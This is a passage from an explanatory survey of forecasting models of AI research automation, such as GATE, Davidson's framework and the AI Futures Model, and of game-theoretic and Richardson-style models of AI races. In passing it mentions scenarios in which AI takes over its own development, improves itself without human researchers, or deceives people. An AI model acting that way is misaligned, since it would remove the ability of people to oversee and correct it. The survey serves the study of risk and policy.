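The values 0.4 and 0.32 come from *GATE* (2025), an economic model by the research organisation Epoch AI. Its λ is based mainly on data from the chess program Stockfish, which may be a poor guide to research on general AI. Real progress cannot become infinite, so modellers usually add a ceiling that slows it as algorithms approach the best possible.

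Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates λ/β by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth in the number of human researchers. Efficiency probably grew faster, which implies a ratio above 1. But this comparison attributes all the efficiency gains to the researchers, although they also had more compute every year.

Unlike World3's capital equation, the research equation has no outflow, since algorithms don't wear out as factories do. World3's industrial capital shrinks when investment is too low to replace what wears out. With no outflow, A can explode or level off, but it can't fall. A model built only on this equation will therefore never show overshoot and collapse, whatever its parameters.

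### How scarce compute can stop the acceleration

Suppose each AI researcher needs a fixed amount of compute to test ideas, and the developer can't get more compute. Once the existing researchers use all of it, additional researchers can't run experiments. The useful amount of L stops growing, and only the rising difficulty of research still affects the growth rate. With β at 0.32, each doubling of A then takes 25% longer than the one before, instead of 5% less time. The acceleration ends even though λ is still greater than β.

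METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses a less extreme version, in which C is compute:

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × C^ζ × A^(−β)

Extra labour always helps here, but progress also depends heavily on compute. The ranges in the note put λ between about 0.1 and 0.35, and β between 0.3 and 1. Labour also grows more slowly than A. If AI can do a fraction f of research tasks and people do the rest, research labour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 2 when AI does half the tasks and 100 when it does 99%. Raising the fraction from 50% to 73% takes between about 4 and 67 times as much *effective compute*, which is compute multiplied by A. If compute and the number of people stayed fixed, progress would slow for every combination of values in these ranges.

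Even so, the median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. METR assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold and human research labour doubles every year until 2029, so A keeps rising quickly even though the loop is too weak to accelerate by itself. The argument that AI will soon do most AI research therefore depends on several more years of rapid growth in compute, but not on λ being greater than β.

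### Davidson's distance and speed

The best-known early simulation of this loop is in Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them.

The method resembles dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is the additional effective compute needed to train the stronger AI. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible. The speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run:

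effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × compute per dollar × dollars spent

If this product grows about 3.2-fold a year, it takes eight years to increase 10,000-fold. The full model adds bottlenecks that this rough calculation leaves out, and they lengthen the time to about 12 years if AI doesn't help with research or the economy. If AI does help, the feedback loop shortens the time to about five years.

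Davidson then ran the model many times with randomly drawn parameters. The median result was 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median was shorter than the best-guess run partly because some combinations of parameters are impossible. For example, if AI that can do everything turns out to be easy to train, the gap between 20% and 100% can't be large.

The model's inputs include the compute needed for full automation, the growth of investment, and the returns to research on algorithms and hardware. Its outputs include paths for algorithms, hardware, spending and GDP. The model leaves out training data and delays in deploying AI, and it can't predict whether a system will deceive people. It also assumes that the algorithms of 2020 could have produced fully capable AI with enough compute, so new ideas only reduce the compute needed for training.

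With Davidson's own parameters, the model originally gave 2040 as the date for AI that can do all cognitive work. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), more recent data on compute and algorithms move this date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, without any change to the model's structure.

### GATE's loop through the economy

In *GATE*, AI automates tasks, which raises world output, and part of that output pays for chips and research that let AI automate more tasks. The research equation has the same form as before, but spending replaces labour. Users can set the cost of adding compute, the compute needed for full automation and the value people place on future consumption. The model then calculates output, consumption, investment and the share of tasks that AI can do.

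Several balancing loops limit growth. Chips fail or become obsolete at a rate of 30% a year. Expanding quickly costs disproportionately more, since a chip factory takes about two years to build. Algorithmic progress slows as efficiency approaches a ceiling, with the growth rate proportional to the remaining distance on a logarithmic scale. The default ceiling is 10,000 times the efficiency of 2025 (the explanation beside the table says 100,000), so other things being equal, the growth rate has halved when efficiency reaches 100 times its starting level. In most of METR's simulations, efficiency rises at least a thousandfold by 2035, so the ceiling could matter within a decade.

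The default for λ is unclear. The parameter table for software gives 0.0625, which is outside the range of 0.14 to 1 printed beside it, while the explanation gives 0.14. The second number must be the right one, because the published value of the constant in front of the equation follows from it:

0.7 × (5 billion)^(−0.14) = 0.0307

With λ at 0.14 and β at 0.32, the ratio λ/β is only 0.44. Doubling research spending raises the growth rate by 10%, while doubling algorithmic efficiency lowers it by 20%. To keep progress steady, spending would have to grow almost fivefold each time efficiency doubled.

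Epoch AI obtains 0.14 by multiplying the Stockfish estimate of 0.4 by 0.35, because it assumes that extra money buys proportionally less extra labour. This is reasonable for human researchers, who take years to train. But if money can buy chips that run AI researchers, 0.4 may be more accurate, which would make the ratio 1.25. The conversion factor therefore determines whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate. Users can change λ before a simulation starts, but it stays fixed during the run, so the model can't represent research becoming less dependent on people.

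*GATE* acknowledges that it does not model data, or technical progress outside AI. It also has a single planner make all the investment decisions for the benefit of consumers, so companies do not compete with each other.

### A curve that reaches infinity

AI Futures Project became widely known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. A separate model supported the scenario's dates. One of its methods extrapolated METR's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. The extrapolation started at 15 minutes for an 80% success rate, with a doubling time of 4.5 months.

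The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. They gave about the same to a *superexponential* curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a time T, all the doublings together take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling, or 45 months in this case.

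| Doublings | Time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 months | 0 months |
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20 | 262,000 hours | 90 months | 40 months |
| 40 | 275 billion hours | 180 months | 44 months |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Never | 45 months |

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal criticised this curve in detail in 2025. The date on which the curve reaches infinity does not depend on the starting level, so an AI that could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond would reach infinity on the same date. A reader lowered the starting horizon in the actual simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026. On the superexponential curve, an AI starting at 15 nanoseconds takes 44 months to reach 15 minutes and one more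 month to pass every possible task length.

The forecasters never used the infinite part of the curve, because they switched to another method once it passed the threshold they thought a superhuman coder needed. But the curve's shape also affects the forecast before that point. Eli Lifland set the threshold at a horizon of ten years of work and a colleague set it at six weeks, an 80-fold difference. With a constant doubling time, this disagreement moves the forecast by 28 months. On the superexponential curve it moves the forecast by about eight months, so the assumed shape hides most of the uncertainty about the threshold.

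AI Futures Project makes a good argument for some upward bend. If AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its time horizon has to become infinite at some point. This doesn't show that the bend has already begun, or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last instead of 2%. The forecasters had also argued that shorter delays between training and release made the trend steeper. But titotal pointed out that shorter delays make progress between public releases look faster than it is, so correcting for them would flatten the recent trend.

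Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He disagreed with titotal on method but accepted some of his points, agreed to drop the argument about release delays, and let the 10% figure vary in a revised version.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 AI Futures Project replaced its old model with the AI Futures Model, which predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. The group attributes the change mostly to better modelling of how much AI speeds up research before full automation, and less to new evidence. The new model keeps the superexponential curve, though users can choose another shape.

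The model takes forecasts of compute and human labour as inputs, along with estimates of how well AI can code and how hard research is. Its main output is how AI's ability to do and speed up AI research changes over time, which it uses to date several milestones. The first is the *Automated Coder*, the point at which a leading developer would rather lose its human programmers than its AI programmers. The next is when AI matches the best human researchers in *research taste*, the judgement used in choosing and interpreting experiments. After that, AI improves itself without human researchers.

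Algorithmic efficiency follows the research feedback equation, with *research effort* in place of labour. Research effort is the number of experiments the developer can run, adjusted for diminishing returns, multiplied by research taste. Programmers and compute both contribute to experiments, but neither can fully replace the other, so compute soon limits the gains from automated coding. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. If taste doubles m times whenever effective compute doubles, and m is greater than β, progress accelerates even with fixed compute. This condition has the same form as λ > β, with taste in place of labour, and it holds in 38% of simulations with Lifland's parameters.

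Getting past the compute limit therefore depends on research taste, which is very hard to measure. One source of evidence on how much taste varies between people is a survey with only 12 responses. AI Futures Project states that data support only some of the parameters and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". Donella Meadows said much the same of World3. The model also leaves out the automation of chip design and production, and it assumes that training data improve as fast as algorithms do.

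METR found that changing the parameter for superexponential growth can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, so the successor model has the same problem that titotal identified in the original. The simpler METR model drops this parameter, along with research taste and complete automation, and reduces the number of parameters from 33 to 8. It still gives 2032 for 99% automation, which is good evidence that an early date doesn't depend on the disputed superexponential curve. But it keeps the research feedback equation, so it doesn't test whether an early date depends on that equation. Kwa thinks that checking the model against the years before 2026 is probably not feasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. World3 had the same problem, because the equations behind its collapse hardly affected its output for the historical period.

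The group has revised its estimates several times. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, because new AI systems had done better than the group expected. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

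By August 2026, the group no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knew which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder and that people disagreed strongly about the superexponential trend. They added two other ways to set the threshold, developers' revenue and coding uplift, and preferred uplift. Their forecasts below for the Automated Coder combine the model with their own judgement and assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

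| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people who share a model and most of their evidence thus differ by 40 years on when they can be 90% sure.

### A forecast from three numbers

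*Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI tools speed up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so Lifland and colleagues assume that the gain, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. The time until uplift reaches the threshold for an Automated Coder is then

months = doubling time × log₂((threshold − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting 21 months from August 2026 puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028. The other rows change one number at a time.

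| Present uplift | Doubling time | Threshold | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | April 2030 |

The threshold matters least, since raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. This is an advantage over time horizons, where estimates of the threshold differed 80-fold.

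Present uplift matters more, and the evidence on it conflicts. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic employees reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey. Using 4 instead of 1.04 changes the forecast by more than two and a half years.

The doubling time comes from the same kind of survey. Employees' estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newest model was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. If employees always report twice the real gain, the doubling time is still right, but a forecast that starts from their figure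 predicts each gain one doubling time too early. If they exaggerate more as the tools become more popular, the doubling time is wrong too.

This simple calculation has no feedback loop. It extends a trend without modelling its causes, so it can't show what would happen if compute stopped growing. The full model can, and it gives similar dates under the group's current assumptions. Lifland and colleagues also found that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which they considered somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates, because the same forecasters chose the parameters for all the methods. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

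### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate how much more effective compute a new AI system represents, divide by the growth in the compute used to train it, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Suppose effective compute rises 100-fold. If researchers think training compute rose 20-fold when it really rose only 5-fold, they will conclude that algorithms improved 5-fold instead of 20-fold.

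Outsiders often have to estimate how much compute a developer used. The figure in *GATE* for Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra, for example, combines hardware details with an estimate inferred from benchmark scores. Inferring compute from scores assumes a known relation between compute and performance, so the result can't show how much of the performance came from better algorithms. If outside estimates of compute are too high by a growing margin, analysts will attribute to compute some progress that came from algorithms. Kwa lists measuring algorithmic progress as one of two key uncertainties behind forecast dates. The models also start from very different rates of efficiency growth, 70% a year in *GATE* and fivefold a year in METR's model.

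Whether faster algorithmic progress implies a stronger feedback loop depends on what caused the progress. Labour and compute have grown together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Suppose both have doubled every year and algorithmic efficiency has doubled every nine months. With β at 0.3, any exponents for labour and compute that add to 0.4 reproduce this record exactly. The last row below shows what happens if compute then stops growing and AI research labour grows in proportion to A.

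| | Labour drives progress | Compute drives most progress |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for labour | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Exponent for compute | 0 | 0.3 |
| Doubling time so far | 9 months | 9 months |
| Each later doubling takes | 7% less time | 15% more time |

The same past can therefore lead to an explosion or a slowdown, as with the combinations of capital lifetime and capital-output ratio in World3. More years of steady growth in both inputs wouldn't show which to expect, but a developer might find out by giving similar research teams very different amounts of compute and comparing their results.

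A single measure of efficiency also mixes different kinds of progress, much as World3 puts lead and pesticides into one stock of pollution. *GATE* acknowledges that some new methods may only make familiar tasks cheaper, while others make new tasks possible. If recent gains mostly made familiar tasks cheaper, a model that treats them as steps towards full automation will give dates that are too early.

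### From capabilities to effects

The research equation predicts what AI could do, which may differ greatly from what organisations do with it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the speed of human, organisational and institutional change limits how fast AI spreads through the economy. Their objection would matter even if the capability forecasts were right.

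Davidson's result shows how large the difference could be. His milestones count a task as automatable if organisations could profitably automate it within a year by making that a priority, but many organisations won't prioritise it. In an invented example, suppose the share of tasks that AI could automate rises from 20% to 100% in three years, while actual use starts at 20% and closes a tenth of the remaining gap each year. When AI first becomes able to automate every task, organisations use it for about 31% of them. Ten years later, they use it for about 75%.

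This delay should matter less for AI research itself, because a developer can start using its own new system almost immediately. But AI may take over some parts of research more slowly than others, such as choosing a research direction, which is harder to check than much of coding. If AI takes over 90% of research tasks and people have to keep doing the rest, research labour rises at most tenfold in METR's equation, however good AI becomes at the 90%.

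Slow adoption could also weaken the loop by shrinking developers' budgets. *GATE* can represent part of this effect, because its research spending depends on economic output. The AI Futures Model and METR's simpler version take the future supply of compute as given, so developers in both models would get the same chips on the same dates even if slow adoption left them with much less revenue than expected.

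## How rivalry between developers is put into equations

The research feedback equation describes how fast a developer's algorithms improve, but it leaves out competitors. A model of an AI race also needs a rule for how one developer responds when another pulls ahead. The simplest rule is a fixed reaction, which Lewis Fry Richardson used in the 1930s to describe arms races between countries. Most models of AI races instead let each player choose its best response to the others. Their results differ on whether a race becomes safer with fewer competitors, more openness or greater danger, mainly because they make different assumptions about who can cause a disaster and who can respond to whom.

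### Richardson's arms race

Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, treated each side's arms as a stock. With x for one side's arms and y for the other's, the equations are

dx/dt = k × y − a × x + g

dy/dt = m × x − b × y + h

The reaction terms k and m measure how strongly each side arms in response to the other. The restraint terms a and b measure how much each side holds back because of the burden of its own arms. The grievances g and h lead each side to build weapons even if its rival has none. Restraint gives each side a balancing loop, and the two reactions together form a reinforcing loop.

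Suppose the second side permanently adds one unit of arms. The first side responds until its extra burden cancels the extra threat, which takes k/a units. The second side answers each of those with m/b units of its own, so the original unit comes back as km/(ab) units. If this is less than 1, every round of responses is smaller than the last and the race levels off. If it is more than 1, the rounds keep growing. The race is therefore stable when the product of the restraint terms exceeds the product of the reaction terms:

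a × b > k × m

A stable race settles at x = (bg + kh) / (ab − km), so the grievances g and h affect the level it reaches but not whether it stops. In the table below, both sides have a restraint term of 0.5 and a grievance of 10.

| Reaction term of both sides | Final arms of each side |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.40 | 100 |
| 0.45 | 200 |
| 0.50 | No limit, growth of 10 units a year |
| 0.60 | No limit, growth approaching 10% a year |

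Richardson tested the equations on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side, and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other, from 1909 to 1913. If both sides have the same reaction and restraint terms, adding the two equations gives

d(x + y)/dt = (k − a) × (x + y) + (g + h)

The yearly increase in total spending should then form a straight line when plotted against the total. Spending rose from about £199 million to £289 million, and the four yearly increases lay close to a line with a slope of 0.73. A positive slope means reaction was stronger than restraint, so the race was unstable, and it ended in war in 1914.

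Four points are little evidence, and the slope gives only the difference between k and a. The total could have followed the same line if each alliance had ignored the other and raised its budget in proportion to how far its own spending exceeded some fixed base level. Later researchers fitted the equations to other rivalries with mixed results. India and Pakistan gave some of the better fits. For the United States and the Soviet Union, many studies found that a country's own previous budget predicted its spending better than its rival's budget did.

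Richardson said the equations showed what people would do "if they did not stop to think". A side with a fixed reaction can't foresee that its purchases will provoke a response, offer a treaty or decide to react differently next year. The equations also leave out accidents and any point at which one side wins. These omissions may matter less for a race to build warships, where the hundredth ship adds less than the first, than for a race in which the last discovery could be worth more than all the others.

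### Cutting safety to win

In game theory, each player chooses what to do instead of reacting in a fixed way. Modellers look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the race to build AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, and avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at full enmity (e = 1) a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

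Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by a margin Δ. The runner-up could win by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets s × (1 − e). The leader is therefore secure only if

s ≤ Δ / e

With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 80%. If the teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, they have to weigh the average effect of cutting safety. For n teams with capabilities between 0 and 1 and enmity e, the equilibrium safety level is s = 1/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the probability of disaster with full enmity.

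| Teams | Capabilities unknown | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% |

More teams and more information both raise the risk. More information raises it because the teams' capabilities are often close, and a leader that knows its margin is thin can't take many safety precautions without risking its lead. But each team chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can use the information to detect that a rival has cut safety and respond.

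### A bargain between leader and laggard

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, combines strategic choice with stocks that change over time. Two states each have a stock of AI knowledge, and in every period each decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery that adds to the state's stock, but it may also cause a failure that harms both states. The race ends when one state's knowledge reaches an unknown level at which it discovers transformative AI. The winner then receives lasting benefits and the loser suffers lasting harm.

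The leader can also share what it knows. In the bargain that Stafford and Trager study, the laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one. If either breaks the deal, both race from then on. The inspiration for this bargain is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear energy. Regular payments of money would work less well than shared knowledge, which keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race. Once the leader was far enough ahead, it would have no reason to keep paying, and the laggard would foresee this.

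When research brings large immediate benefits and winning matters a lot, the bargain may hold only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning, while a leader three discoveries ahead prefers to stop sharing because it has little to fear. Both cooperate only when the gap is two. When the immediate benefits are small, a laggard that falls far enough behind gives up even without a bargain. A Richardson equation can't reproduce this pattern, because the laggard's response to the same gap depends on what it expects the leader to do.

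### Pacing and racing

By 2026, AI companies were publicly discussing a coordinated slowdown, and economists asked when competing firms would stick to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. If the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at the rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at the rate β as its rival's capability rises.

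The result depends on the rate of disaster during a race, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single *effective hazard*. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, values they use in an example, there are two cutoffs.

| Effective hazard | What the firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | They race, and a lasting agreement to pace is impossible |
| 0.5 to 1 | They may both race or both pace |
| Above 1 | They can pace, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium |

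The lower cutoff is (1 − g) × (α − β), the extra profit growth each firm gets if both race instead of keeping level with safety. When the hazard is below this gain, a firm prefers to race even if its rival follows. The upper cutoff is (1 − g) × α, the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races on. When the hazard is above this loss, a leader gains from slowing down for a while even against a rival that never will. Between the cutoffs, each firm does what it expects the other to do. Two industries with identical parameters could therefore behave in opposite ways, and a forecaster couldn't predict which way an industry would go by measuring those parameters more accurately.

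Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs and makes pacing easier. But the model has no research feedback, so a firm at full speed advances at the same rate however capable its AI already is.

### Competition for a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When more firms split the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

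When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. According to UChicago Harris's summary (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical number. Below that number, more resources may improve safety because firms can pursue both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a market with many firms and increase it in a market with few.

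### A calibrated race between three labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how large the effects of rivalry might be. In the model, three labs race from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and each chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capabilities research. The first to finish has the best chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Unlike Fudenberg and Koh's model, Gan's includes research feedback, with the same computing power producing progress ten times as fast at the end of the race as at the start.

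The central calculation asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab accepts it. Discounting makes later profits worth 0.25% less per month. Under a rule that binds every lab, this is the only cost, because equal delay leaves everyone's chance of the prize unchanged. A lab that waits alone also loses part of its chance of winning, which costs it another 2.5%. And it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, because the other two labs bear the rest. The reduction it requires is therefore

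3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25% a month

or 33 times as much as under the common rule.

| | Computing power for research | Duration | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab adopts the common-rule share alone | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for the others | Not given | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

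It takes both competition for the prize and the shared danger to explain such a fast race. Without competition for the prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 12%. If the labs still competed but each counted all the danger it caused, it would be 33%.

The first row of the table consists of inputs, not findings. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by AI Futures Project, assumed the 50%, and adjusted the strength of the competition until the model reproduced it. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, a much smaller benefit. The model can't reproduce a 50% share if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months.

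The benefit of waiting also depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. In the model, safety knowledge grows steadily, and each year cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. After 69 months, about 0.3% of the danger remains. Gan derived this rate from AI Futures Project's judgement that strict regulation would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, which the model treats as the effect of a 12-month pause. No data support five more years of progress at the same rate. Without any safety learning, delay would only expose the world to dangerous systems for longer, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

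### Why the conclusions conflict

Researchers disagree most directly about how the number of competitors affects risk. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that two players are the most reckless and that additional rivals make everyone more careful. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which Polborn co-wrote a year later, more firms increase the danger.

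The opposite results come from different assumptions about who causes a disaster and what players gain from recklessness. In Polborn's 2025 model, every player ends up with a working technology, and the least restrained one determines the risk for all. A player that loosens its restrictions therefore endangers itself whether or not it wins. With many rivals, a small loosening also does less for its chance of winning. The incentive to loosen is proportional to

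(N − 1) / (N × (N + π))

where N is the number of players and π is the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe. If π is 0.5, this falls from 0.20 with two players to 0.17 with four and 0.09 with ten. But if winning is worth three times the loss, the incentive is highest with three players. Two is the worst number only when players have more to lose from a catastrophe than to gain from victory, which is plausible if the catastrophe is human extinction.

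In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a team that cuts safety bears the consequences only if it wins. With more teams, each is less likely to win, and cutting safety becomes more attractive. Gan shows that changing such an assumption can change the results of a single model. If the danger from the whole industry stays the same as labs join, each lab is responsible for a smaller part of it and races harder. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may race less hard, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. A regulator deciding whether to merge AI companies would need to know whether danger comes mainly from the winner, from the most reckless lab or from all labs together.

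More information raises the risk in *Racing to the Precipice*, but Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder. If a firm's new AI stays secret until release, the firm can race undetected and build a lead that its rival can't erase. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay before rivals learn of a new system is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased systems could shorten it. The results differ because firms in their model can respond to what they learn, while teams in the older model choose only once.

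Even when firms can respond, faster detection doesn't always help. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that a firm can't restart once it has stopped, so each firm wants to see the other stop first. If detection is slow, both may race until disaster strikes. But if they also doubt that the rival will ever stop, somewhat faster detection can make waiting for confirmation more tempting and destroy an agreement to stop together, while very fast detection restores it.

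In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a greater danger makes firms more cautious, whereas *The Suicide Region* (2025) concludes that a race stops only if developers bear the losses from ruin themselves. The difference depends on whether one player's restraint can reduce the danger. When the leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model pauses, the most advanced AI stops improving, at least until the rival catches up, so pausing protects the firm's own profits. If disaster is equally likely whatever one player does, it does not affect that player's decision, however terrible it would be.

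The models also differ on whether one company's restraint slows its rivals. UChicago Harris reports that if a firm credibly commits to more safety, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, the response to a small act of restraint depends on the prize. With three labs, the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab keeps if it doesn't win, and speed up if it is worth less. The calibrated prize is exactly three times as large, so the others don't respond to a small act of restraint. When one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, the others do slow down, but the risk falls only 27% as much as it would if all three made the same cut.

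### How people play a race

Richardson's reaction terms have to be estimated from data or guessed, and game theorists assume that players calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) instead measures what people do. It analyses the choices of 338 online participants, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology.

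In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average length was nine rounds. The player in front won 100 units of experimental money, or half in a tie. But a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The probability of this was the share of rounds they had played Unsafe multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

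Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment. They expected that a higher cap would lead to more Safe choices and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their behaviour. The data supported neither prediction. Participants played Unsafe about as often with a cap of 90% as with one of 60%. The researchers added the 10% treatment later to test a prediction of their model.

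The scoring may explain why the cap had so little effect. The table gives the expected payoff from a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays Safe.

| Unsafe rounds | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| All nine | 109 | 49 | 12 |

One Unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize, with a setback risk of at most 10%. A higher cap makes playing Unsafe every round a bad idea, but it hardly reduces the temptation to play Unsafe once to get ahead.

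The finding in the paper's title came from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns after the planned tests and is more likely to turn up chance results. The clearest pattern was that participants who had just played Safe in a level race had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just played Unsafe. People who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

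The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant when the analysis left out the participant's first choice (p = 0.113). If the participant had just played Unsafe and the opponent Safe, then by the same estimates those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the pattern as fear of falling behind, but a player without that fear would also have reason to take a risk when behind and play Safe when ahead, because even a narrow lead wins the entire prize.

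The experiment therefore gives modellers more reason to have developers react to a rival's latest move than to the size of the gap between them. It doesn't provide a value to use in a model of an AI race. Its estimates are associations and don't prove causation. A setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas most game-theoretic models of AI races concern a disaster that strikes everyone. The rule may also depend on who is playing. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models given the same game followed more extreme strategies than people did, and varied less.

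## System dynamics models of AI arms races and regulation

Some researchers have applied World3's method, system dynamics, to military competition in AI and to the politics of AI regulation. A Dutch team ran thousands of simulations of a race between two nations for autonomous weapons. Two researchers in the United States diagrammed the feedback loops in a competition for national computing power but left simulating them to future work. A team from AI Safety Camp, an online research programme, built a model of how public pressure could slow or pause AI development. The MIT team could compare World3 with 70 years of history, but none of these modellers had a similar record.

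### Two nations building autonomous weapons

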